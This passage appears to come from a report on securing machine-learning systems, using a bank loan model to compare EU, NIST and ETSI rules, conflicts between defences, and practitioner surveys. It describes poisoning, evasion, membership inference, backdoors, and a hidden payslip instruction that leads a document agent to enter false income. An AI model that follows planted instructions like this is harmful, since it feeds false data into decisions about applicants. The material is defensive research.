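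None of this applies to the loan model yet. The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. The new date for AI safety components in products already covered by EU product law is 2 August 2028.

Dhiman summarises scholars who object that the categories of high-risk use are largely fixed in advance, may misjudge the actual risk, and rely more on procedures than on continuing assessment of the system. The payslip agent illustrates the difficulty. Its job is to read documents, which sounds harmless, but a hidden instruction can make it enter a false income that the loan model then uses. The agent probably belongs to the credit assessment, because the score depends on what it enters, though the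 bank might argue that it is a separate clerical tool. Under NIST's approach, the bank would start from the effect on the applicant and would not need to settle the classification first.

### ETSI's baseline and the UK code behind it

In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, released a technical specification that is much closer to a list of instructions. It is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code dated 31 January 2025. The UK's technology department, DSIT, had consulted on a version with 12 principles, and 80% of the 123 responses supported its plan to write a code and then turn it into a global standard. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 13 principles in ETSI's specification, which break down into 72 trackable items.

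The specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, a deadline that does not apply to the bank.

ETSI arranges the principles by phase of the system's life and names the groups each principle mainly applies to. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity.

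| Phase | Principle | Mainly applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians |
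| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | No group named; the provisions address operators and developers |
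| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

Each principle contains several provisions. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The choice between them matters a great deal to the people in the loan example.

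ETSI's standard, like CoSAI's framework, gives the clerk's employer a role. The employer is a data custodian because it controls the integrity of the repayment records, and it must track, secure and check its data. The developer can at least ask for the required checks on the records. But ETSI notes that, with public training data, developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all".

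ETSI also recommends that operators, such as the bank, analyse their logs for anomalies and changes in behaviour, and names data poisoning as a possible cause. Google's framework does not specifically include this task. The analysis could reveal, for example, a sudden rise in refusals from one district. Because it is only a recommendation, a bank could skip it and still conform to the standard.

The provisions on permissions are firmer. When an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators shall grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and shall assess the risk of granting them. For the payslip agent, this is in effect Google's rule on permissions. Developers that give customers an interface to a model shall also apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on the number of queries.

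Past borrowers have weaker protection. Two of the relevant measures are recommendations: threat modelling should address membership inference by name, and developers should check whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct non-public training data. Protecting training data from unauthorised access is a requirement, but it does not prevent membership inference, which works through the model's ordinary answers.

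*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that a security standard must settle which components need protection, what threatens them and what counts as adequate protection. The ETSI standard covers components and threats fairly well, but it is nearly as open-ended as NIST on adequacy. It requires developers and operators to make sure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't specify the number of attacks, their strength or the success rate. Operators choose controls based on their own risk tolerance and the cost. A separate ETSI document gives guidance on assessing conformity, and an assessor can easily confirm that a company has an inventory, a recovery plan or a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Without an agreed test, it is harder to confirm that the model withstands attacks.

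ETSI's standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation in the standard's catalogue entry. This suggests that a developer could not use conformity with the standard alone to prove compliance with Article 15, although much of the work would probably be useful for both.

### What each stakeholder can demand

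The three instruments give the people around the loan model different things to ask for, and different people to ask:

| Stakeholder | NIST framework, if the organisation adopts it | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | ETSI standard, if the organisation adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Documentation of residual risk from the developer | A model that meets Article 15, and information about it, from the developer | Security testing, available patches and warnings of unresolved threats from the developer |
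| Loan officer | Documentation of residual risk and of the system's limits | A system that allows human oversight | Guidance on failure modes, and notice before the model changes, from the bank |
| Past borrowers | An examination of privacy risks | Indirect protection through the rules on data and cybersecurity | Indirect protection through the rules on training data |
| Applicant | A way to report problems and appeal, and news of incidents | Indirect protection through the duties of the developer and the bank | Support after an incident, as a recommendation |
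| Regulator | Whatever the organisation has documented | Documentation, logs and a conformity assessment | Logs and an audit trail |

The NIST framework offers the applicant the most on paper, but it is voluntary. A bank that has not adopted it owes the applicant nothing under it, and a bank that has adopted it can still choose which outcomes to pursue. The Act's duties are mandatory for both the developer and the bank, and a regulator can act on an applicant's behalf even if the applicant does not understand what poisoning is.

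ETSI's standard mostly helps the companies in the chain deal with one another. A developer that knows of a threat it can't resolve must tell the bank, and the bank must tell its end-users. The standard requires no further warnings, so an applicant who fills in a form for a loan officer may never hear of the problem, because the applicant is not clearly an end-user.

ETSI defines "affected entities" as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes an applicant whom a bank refuses because of a model's score. The wording is probably a drafting error, since NIST's otherwise very similar definition of affected individuals covers people "directly or indirectly affected". Even if the wording were corrected, ETSI's only provision on helping these people would be a recommendation to support them during and after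 an incident. It advises companies to agree the procedure in contracts with end-users.

While it waits for the Act, the bank could write ETSI's provisions into its contracts with the developer and the company that supplies repayment records. It could change "should" to "shall" in the provisions that matter, including the one on looking for signs of poisoning. The bank would have to add the figures itself, such as how many altered applications in a hundred the model may misjudge before the developer must fix it.

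## What happens when defences are combined

A developer who has to keep within such a limit will probably retrain the loan model to resist altered applications. If the bank later worries about past borrowers' privacy, the developer can add a defence against membership inference, and do the same for other attacks. Choosing a defence for each attack as it is noticed, without considering the whole system or its goals, is called case-by-case mitigation. It would work well if defences were independent, but many of them change the same training data or parameters, so a defence against one attack can make another easier.

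### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed how seven kinds of defence affect eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. They conjecture that two properties of trained models, overfitting and memorisation, cause the side effects. Overfitting concerns the model as a whole:

overfitting = accuracy on training records − accuracy on held-back records

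Memorisation concerns a single record i:

memorisation of i = P(model is right about i, if trained with i) − P(model is right about i, if trained without i)

Suppose a borrower from a small district earned well, had few debts and defaulted anyway. If models trained with her record predict her default 95% of the time, and models trained without it only 20% of the time, her memorisation score is 0.75, which means the models' accuracy on her case comes mostly from her own record.

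The records a model memorises are mostly rare or mislabelled, and this connects the three kinds of risk. A memorised record has more influence on the model's behaviour, which makes membership inference easier. It also tends to lie near the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from approval to refusal, so a small change to the application can flip the result. When a group has few records, the model has little else to learn from, so it is more likely to make wrong decisions about that group's members.

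### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion. Instead of the ordinary average loss, it minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause with a limited change d to each record:

average worst loss = (1/n) × Σ max ℓ(h(xᵢ + d), yᵢ), over all changes d no larger than r

For each past loan, the algorithm searches for the change that would most increase the model's error, then adjusts the parameters so that the model also classifies the altered loan correctly. This pushes the decision boundary away from most of the training records, so a broker has to falsify more to cross it. The model also relies less on features that predict well but are easy to manipulate, which reduces its accuracy on honest applications.

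Training on the altered copies weakens privacy because the model memorises more about the area around each training record in order to classify the copies correctly. Its behaviour on those records then differs more from its behaviour on records it has not seen, and membership inference relies on that difference. More training data reduces the problem, and a larger model makes it worse. Rare classes also end up less robust than common ones.

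The survey includes a method for predicting a defence's side effects on other risks. A user lists the factors that link the defence to a risk, such as model size or the distance of records from the decision boundary, and checks whether each would raise or lower the risk. For adversarial training and membership inference, four of the six shared factors point to a lower risk, but experiments found a higher one. The method gets this case right only if the user knows that the difference between training records and other records matters most, so it is better at explaining known side effects than predicting new ones.

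### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one borrower. For any set of possible results O:

P(result in O, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in O, trained on D′) + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε gives a stronger guarantee. δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. In the usual method, the developer calculates how much each record would change the parameters during training, scales down any change above a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. If the limit is 1, a typical loan with a change of size 0.8 is not scaled down, but an unusual loan with a change of size 4 is reduced to 1.

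Differential privacy protects the borrower in the small district, but it also keeps the model from learning much about people like her. Accuracy falls most for underrepresented groups, and a smaller ε widens the gap. Training records can also end up closer to the decision boundary, so brokers may have to falsify less to change a decision. This last effect depends on the settings, and one experiment in the survey found that a model could be both differentially private and robust.

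### Side effects of other defences

Removing outliers, meaning records that look unlike the rest, is a common way to clean poisoned training data. It could remove the repayment records that the clerk falsifies, but it could also remove honest records from a small district because few others resemble them. It may also reduce some past borrowers' privacy, because once the developer retrains without the most exposed records, the model memorises others whose owners were safer before.

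The survey's findings for five defences that a bank might consider are roughly these:

| Defence | Evasion | Poisoning | Model extraction | Membership inference | Unequal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Still possible | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Outlier removal | Lower | Lower | Unstudied | Higher | Higher |
| Differential privacy | Usually higher | Disputed | Unstudied | Lower | Higher |
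| Fairness training | Higher | Higher | Unstudied | Higher | Lower |
| Explanations of decisions | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Easier to detect, but explanations can themselves be uneven |

Side effects can also be helpful. The survey's own experiment used census records, which resemble loan applications, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Fairness training cut accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. The less favoured racial group's rate of favourable predictions rose from 46.5% to 93.7% of the other group's rate, and the equivalent figure for sex rose from 29.7% to 90.5%. Fairness training also made people's records harder to reconstruct from the model's outputs, but this benefit vanished when the model used 20 or 30 features instead of 10.

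Researchers had not studied 14 of the survey's 56 pairs of defence and risk. According to the survey, its framework shows correlation, not causation. A bank can use the table to decide what to test, but not to find the size of any effect on its own model.

### A loan model that passes every test

The figures in this example are illustrative but consistent with the kinds of side effect in the survey. A developer adds three defences to the bank's loan model in turn: outlier removal against the clerk, adversarial training against the brokers, and differential privacy to protect past borrowers. Each defence has its own test, and the developer allows each one to reduce accuracy by up to three percentage points. The test set contains 10,000 applications, including 250 from creditworthy people in one small district.

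| Measure | Original model | After outlier removal | After adversarial training | After differential privacy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 91% | 88% | 85% | At least 88% |
| Planted false defaults found | None | 90% | 90% | 90% | At least 80% |
| Brokers' altered applications approved | 60% | 60% | 12% | 24% | At most 15% |
| Correct guesses about who was in the training data (chance is 50%) | 57% | 58% | 65% | 52% | At most 55% |
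| Creditworthy applicants refused in the district | 20 of 250 | 33 of 250 | 43 of 250 | 60 of 250 | At most 30 of 250 |

Every defence passes its test. Outlier removal finds 90% of the planted defaults, adversarial training cuts the brokers' success rate to 12%, and differential privacy brings the accuracy of guesses about past borrowers close to chance. No step lowers the model's accuracy by more than three points.

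The bank's final model is nevertheless less accurate than the bank needs, and it approves 24% of the altered applications. Differential privacy undid part of the protection against brokers, and nobody retested that protection. In the district, the model refuses 60 creditworthy applicants, twice the agreed maximum. The 40 extra refusals barely affect overall accuracy because they make up only 0.4% of the test set.

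The regulator requires the figures in the technical file to be within two points of the results for the model in use. The file gives the brokers' success rate as 12%, which was correct for an earlier version of the model. Only the past borrowers get what they need.

Rerunning every test after each change, and breaking down the results by district, would have revealed the extra refusals after the first defence. Looking at the whole system might also have led the bank to check declared incomes, in which case the developer might not have needed adversarial training.

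### Predicting which defences conflict

Many combinations work, and finding them can take less work than trial and error. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a flowchart for checking whether two defences conflict before anyone trains a model. It covers two causes of conflict: a later defence can overwrite an earlier one's changes, or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on.

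1. If both defences apply at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or all the data. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they apply at different stages, check whether the earlier defence makes use of a weakness. If it doesn't, they are compatible.
3. If it does, they conflict when the later defence protects against that weakness.

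Removing malicious backdoors from a model can also remove its watermark. A developer can watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor, then use it later to prove that a rival stole a copy. In one experiment, the owner could detect this mark in 99.9% of test images of clothing. After the model was fine-tuned to remove malicious backdoors, the figure fell to 10.2%, about what chance would give with ten types of clothing.

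Duddu and colleagues used the flowchart to make predictions about 30 previously untested pairs of defences, then ran the experiments. The predictions were correct for 27 pairs. Both defences kept working without any adjustment in 22 of the pairs, and in one more after the researchers tuned the settings. Sets of three also worked. For example, a model for clothing images kept its robustness and its watermark when the researchers combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the model's answers.

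Before tuning, the flowchart missed three of the eight real conflicts, and these were its only mistakes. One miss was serious. After adversarial training, a model that guessed from photographs whether people were under 30 got 37% of altered images right. When the researchers then pruned it, removing parameters that might hold a backdoor, that figure fell to zero. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 73% to 80%, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the model had improved.

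In the loan example, the flowchart would have flagged adversarial training and differential privacy, because both change the whole model during training. The study did not test such pairs. Other researchers have designed training methods that combine the two, but the bank's developer would have to replace the standard tools with a specialised one.

The flowchart would not have flagged the refusals in the district as a conflict. It only checks whether each defence still does its own job, and none of the bank's defences was meant to protect those applicants.

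### Landseer and 700 combinations

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part system that runs combinations of defences instead of predicting their results. The first part takes the published code for a defence, checks that it gives results within 3% of those in the original paper, assigns it to one of four stages (before, during or after training, or deployment), and packages it as a tool that can exchange data and models with others. The second runs every valid combination of these tools, reusing steps that combinations share. The third compares each combination with the same combination minus one tool. It ignores changes of less than 2%, classes those above 5% as severe, and looks for the smallest set of tools in which a change appears.

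Getting the defences to run was a large part of the work. Of 35 defences from the literature, 11 had no public code and 6 had faults that the researchers couldn't repair. They dropped another 4, all fairness methods, because Landseer works with images and these were made for tabular data, the rows and columns that a loan model uses. They put 11 tools into the system and generated about 700 combinations.

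Sharma and colleagues compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier research. In eight pairs, the defences conflicted with each other. Adversarial training conflicted with all five defences it was paired with: pruning, watermarking, fingerprinting (identifying a stolen model by its natural characteristics), explanations, and differential privacy at deployment. Differential privacy during training was compatible with outlier removal, pruning, and explanations.

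The results depended on the stage at which defences were applied and on their order. Adversarial training conflicted with pruning, which is applied after training to protect against poisoning, but removing outliers before training improved the results of both defences. Removing outliers before adding a watermark worked better than the reverse, but only when adversarial training or pruning followed. A bank would miss both effects if it recorded only which defences it uses.

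Tools that act before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. This figure overstates the problem because Landseer also counts improvements as interference. Some results for larger sets are hard to interpret. In one set of five tools, robustness was lower, but adding fingerprinting or explanations, neither of which normally changes the model, raised it sharply.

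Sharma and colleagues also contradict some earlier findings that defences are compatible, including for adversarial training with explanations. Duddu and colleagues had already reported mixed results for that pair. Adversarial training increased the error in explanations for clothing images from 0.12 to 0.22 but reduced it for faces from 0.59 to 0.15. Compatibility seems to depend on the data, the model and the exact tools, so the bank can't simply copy someone else's list of safe combinations.

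Landseer's own results come from one set of small images and one type of model, and the published comparisons include no fairness defences. Its privacy setting, ε = 50, was also very loose. At that setting, differential privacy allows one person's record to make a result up to e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely. At the ε of 2.89 that Duddu and colleagues used for faces, the limit is about 18 times. A defence that is compatible with privacy at ε = 50 might not be compatible with privacy strong enough to protect past borrowers.

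Landseer also assumes that the defences against individual threats, used together, can handle any attack that combines those threats. This keeps the experiments manageable, because each attack is scored separately. But the 2023 survey describes poisoning meant to make private information easier to infer without reducing the model's accuracy. Differential privacy and outlier removal together might stop it, but separate scores for poisoning and membership inference wouldn't show whether they do. Similarly, separate tests of the bank's payslip agent and the loan model would not cover the route between them.

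A bank that wants to test its own combination of defences could start with AMULET, a software library by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025). They reviewed 11 existing libraries and found none that could measure how a defence against one risk affects another. AMULET does this for eight risks, including unequal treatment of groups, and it accepts tabular data. It could therefore have measured the effect on the district, even though no defence caused it, if the developer had marked the district as a group to check. The developer would have to adjust the default settings, which suit image models.

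### The proof behind continuous updating

Duddu and colleagues left input filtering and data sanitisation out of their experiments because they did not consider them robust. Defences often lose much of their reported protection once attackers adapt, so passing a compatibility test before launch is not enough. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, it argues, supports moving from one-off security to continuous monitoring and updating.

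Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's 2025 classification of attacks, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He considers a language model whose owner has a policy on which prompts to refuse. He treats all the guardrails together as one "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Adding filters produces a larger checker, to which the same argument applies. He assumes at first that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

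The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a large number n and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt x: "Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
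3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. A billion takes 30 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is far shorter than n bits.
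5. A short program would therefore output x, although the checker had verified that no short program could. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

For any checker, then, there are true statements about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. This doesn't establish Vassilev and NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. The unverifiable statements are about the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know this to refuse the prompt. In fact, Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable "and blocks". A guardrail that refuses everything is also finite, and no prompt can get past it. It would be useless, so a theorem about practical guardrails would have to account for how many honest requests they let through.

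Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. If short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, the statement about length is false, so failing to verify it is not a weakness in the checker. Otherwise the earlier argument applies, but it still does not show that an unverifiable statement leads to a successful attack.

The proof also does not show how many successful prompts exist, how hard they are to find, or how an attacker could find them. It covers prompts to language models, so it is relevant to the payslip agent but has little bearing on the loan model, which receives a fixed list of features. It does not cover poisoned repayment records or membership inference.

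NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character prompts using only 26 letters and a space, too many to test, and Vassilev makes the same point about the much longer prompts that real systems accept. He also cites recent experiments in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends having red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails against those they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

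However, each update creates a new combination of defences. A rule that blocks a newly discovered trick in payslips might also reject genuine payslips with an unusual layout, perhaps from a small employer in the same district. The bank would need to rerun all its tests after each update, including the count of creditworthy people it turns away.

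## Why organisations leave models undefended

Someone has to rerun those tests, and surveys suggest that few organisations have anyone doing so. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that about 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those businesses had any security practices for AI risks, according to Intertek's *Key takeaways from the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*.

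DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* (IFF Research, 2025) covers an earlier telephone survey of 350 businesses, conducted in January and February 2024. Of these businesses, 47% had no practices specific to AI, so at most about half had some. The two surveys used different sampling methods, so the apparent drop from half to a quarter may not be real.

These figures measure only how common the problem is. The best evidence on its causes comes from interviews and surveys of people who build models, most of which were conducted by 2023.

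### What practitioners had in place

The Microsoft survey behind MITRE's threat matrix was one of the first. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, mostly in sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and government. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business. Six were ready to assign staff to it, and five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction says that 25 of 28 lacked the right tools, but its detailed results support 22 of 25.)

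When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose evasion. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. None chose a supply chain attack, which now ranks fourth on OWASP's list.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons behind such results by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers. They recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, so as not to attract mainly people who cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and 20 of the 21 had put no defence in place. One had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards.

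This would matter less if attacks were rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 17.3% said yes. When asked what had happened, only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion, but two of those cases were errors by self-driving vehicles that the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, which closely resembles the clerk's, a partner company's employees who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

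The 3.6% could be too high or too low. Some of the five cases may have been accidents, nine other replies were too vague to classify, and companies that don't monitor their models may have missed attacks.

### Misjudging the attacker

Practitioners who know about these attacks often misunderstand them. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their machine learning pipeline and mark where someone could attack it. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One said an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison their neural network, when the attack would arrive in data that users upload. Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and nine believed they already had techniques that worked as defences.

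Some of the nine may have been right, partly by accident. Several companies retrained their models regularly or had people check data, usually to improve quality, and both practices make an attack harder. But a company that doesn't know its manual checks also hinder poisoning may drop them to save money.

Two of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had made more serious mistakes. One was an engineer at a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet. The engineer thought only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could attack the models with altered inputs, although attackers can construct such inputs from queries alone. The other managed data science in banking, where clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, including some that predicted credit scores. The manager worried about data breaches and relied on the security team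 to stop an attacker first, but a client with a valid login never has to get past that team.

In the loan example, the second mistake would affect past borrowers. The bank would agree that their data must not leak and would pay to protect its servers better, but membership inference would be as easy as before.

Courses don't seem to have helped much. Three of Mink's interviewees had come across the subject at university, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

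In February 2026, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues published two newer user studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. In the first, they surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom had come across a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. They report that education in security or privacy went with greater concern about attacks, but their tables don't support this. They used Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of every result at least as unlikely as the one observed, but they calculated only the probability of the observed result. The full test gives p-values of about 0.07 for security education and 0.73 for privacy education, both above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. Only one of the seven people with security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with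 three of the five without it.

The second study gave 15 students two hacking puzzles about a fictional bakery's AI. Twelve solved the first, which involved training a model, but nobody solved the second, which involved poisoning a chatbot, within the 15 minutes allowed. Afterwards more students saw a connection between machine learning and security, but the study didn't test whether they could defend against attacks.

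The 2022 survey of 139 practitioners is better evidence that knowledge matters. The 40 who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated the attacks as more relevant and reported more mitigations than the others did. But concern about attacks could also explain the knowledge, because people who worry about attacks are more likely to read about them.

### A task without an owner

Even an organisation that knows about the attacks may leave its model undefended if nobody is responsible for defending it. Mink's interviewees assigned the job to the security programmer, web developers, the IT department or the company's owner, and one said that no particular person was responsible. Four of Bieringer's 15 participants said the responsibility lay elsewhere, such as with another team or a client. In 2020, organisations that rented machine learning services expected the provider to make those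 services robust, and many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries such as TensorFlow had already been tested against these attacks.

The division of work makes this worse. Different teams often handle data collection, training and deployment, and know little about one another's work, although a poisoning attack involves all three stages. One data scientist told Mink and colleagues that the team simply received data from the client and trained on it.

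In the attack on the loan model, the clerk's employer would see a few edited records, the developer would see a training set that looked normal, and the bank would see some refusals. Someone would have to connect the three to protect the creditworthy applicants in the district. Each company could choose a reasonable measure for its own stage, such as a password policy, a check for missing values or a monthly accuracy report, and none of these would reveal the attack. CoSAI's rule that each activity should have one accountable party is meant to address this problem, and the seven developers who rated threat-modelling methods also asked for clear ownership.

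### No one asks for it

Practitioners mostly learned what a project, employer or client required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company training covered passwords and phishing. The one exception was a defence contractor, who said the team had to raise the subject with its own data suppliers.

Companies do respond when clients demand security. One engineer had earned certificates specifically to convince big clients that the company took data privacy seriously. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security, from November 2025 to January 2026. Around half said that interest was limited when clients believed their existing measures were enough or underestimated the chance or effect of a breach. Seventy percent said more demand from clients would help them expand their services, and 51% said legislation would.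 These providers would profit from both, so their answers call for some caution, but they describe the same indifference that Mink's interviewees saw.

The goals that companies set for their AI show who can make demands of them. Of the 14 Bieringer participants who described their company's AI checklist, 13 listed performance, seven privacy, six security and four fairness. A large client can insist on a certificate before signing a contract, but a loan applicant can't, and a measure that satisfies the client may not help the applicant.

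### Accuracy, time and money

Some practitioners had considered defences and decided against them. One, an engineer, told Mink and colleagues that projects were so short that there was "no time nor energy" for security. The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year in total. A data analyst said accuracy was very important to banks because they don't want to lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt, "not the modelers". The engineer, however, thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

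An organisation can have good reason to refuse a defence. Under the cost formulas of Raff and colleagues, a company that expects few attacks loses money by making its model robust, and defences can also undo one another. But this calculation includes only the company's own costs. Differential privacy would make a bank's model less accurate in daily use, whereas membership inference might cost the bank nothing until a past borrower found out. The bank would therefore tend to choose a cheaper measure, such as deleting names from the records, and consider the borrowers' privacy dealt with.

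In the survey of 139 practitioners, three things predicted how many mitigations an organisation had, while its size did not: whether it had experienced a circumvention, how likely it thought an attack was, and how long it had been working with AI. Organisations may start to defend themselves after a circumvention, or those with more mitigations may notice more circumventions. The list of mitigations also included documentation and incident response plans, so an organisation could report several and still have an unprotected model.

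Better tools would make models easier to defend. Many of Mink's interviewees said they would look for a ready-made defence in the libraries or cloud platforms they already used, but none knew of one. Researchers also struggle to find ready-made defences, as Sharma and colleagues discovered when they collected defences for Landseer.

### The attacker in the literature

Practitioners who turn to research for a threat model may find one that doesn't fit their systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks with the access that real companies give outsiders. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire. The most common arrangement, which 32.8% reported, was to let outsiders send queries and see the answers.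 Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6%, plus an unknown number through public data |
| Backdoor poisoning | Access to the training data and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Access to the model and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
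| Evasion, black-box | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference, which deduces facts about the training data | Access to the model's parameters | 4.8% |

All six attacks are possible against some companies, but researchers often assume the attacker has more access than most companies allow. Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases. Of 16 papers on poisoning in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where outsiders might tamper with it. The attacks in eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only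 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

The mismatch is smaller than these comparisons suggest. A system with no query limit is also open to an attack that needs 1,000 queries, and about 24% of respondents allowed at least that many when the survey's categories are added up. Similarly, a company that takes half its data from public sources is exposed to attacks that need 20%. But no attacker can rewrite everything a company downloads, so the public share is only an upper limit on what an attacker could alter.

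Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine access. If so, training a bank's developers in AI security would not close an online quote service that the sales department wants open.

Researchers also tend to study one model at a time, a criticism that *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes to several research groups. But six of Bieringer's 15 participants described several models or several pipelines in one project. A developer who had read only about attacks on single models would have little reason to look at the route from the payslip agent to the loan model.

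### Paying for the wrong defence

Researchers tend to overestimate the attacker's access, and practitioners tend to underestimate it. Either mistake can waste money.

Suppose the loan model's developer has 100,000 repayment records and buys a tool that removes poisoned ones. Following the literature, the developer tests the tool by falsifying 10% of the records at random, and the tool finds nearly all of them. The clerk falsifies only 200 records, or 0.2%, but they all come from a district with 500 records, so 40% of that district's data is now false. The test didn't measure whether the tool could detect this kind of attack, yet the developer may believe that poisoning is solved.

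The same is true of evasion by the brokers. A developer who imagines an attacker with full knowledge of the model will probably choose adversarial training and accept the loss of accuracy. Planning for the worst case is reasonable, because a model that resists a well-informed attacker should also resist an ignorant one who makes the same kind of change. But a broker who knows nothing about the model may double an applicant's income on a forged payslip, which may go far beyond the changes that adversarial training covers. Checking the income with the employer would cost less than adversarial training and catch more of these forgeries.

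The banking manager's mistaken belief that attackers have to break in first makes stronger logins and firewalls look like the right investment, but they would not stop the brokers or anyone attempting membership inference.

### Whose answers these are

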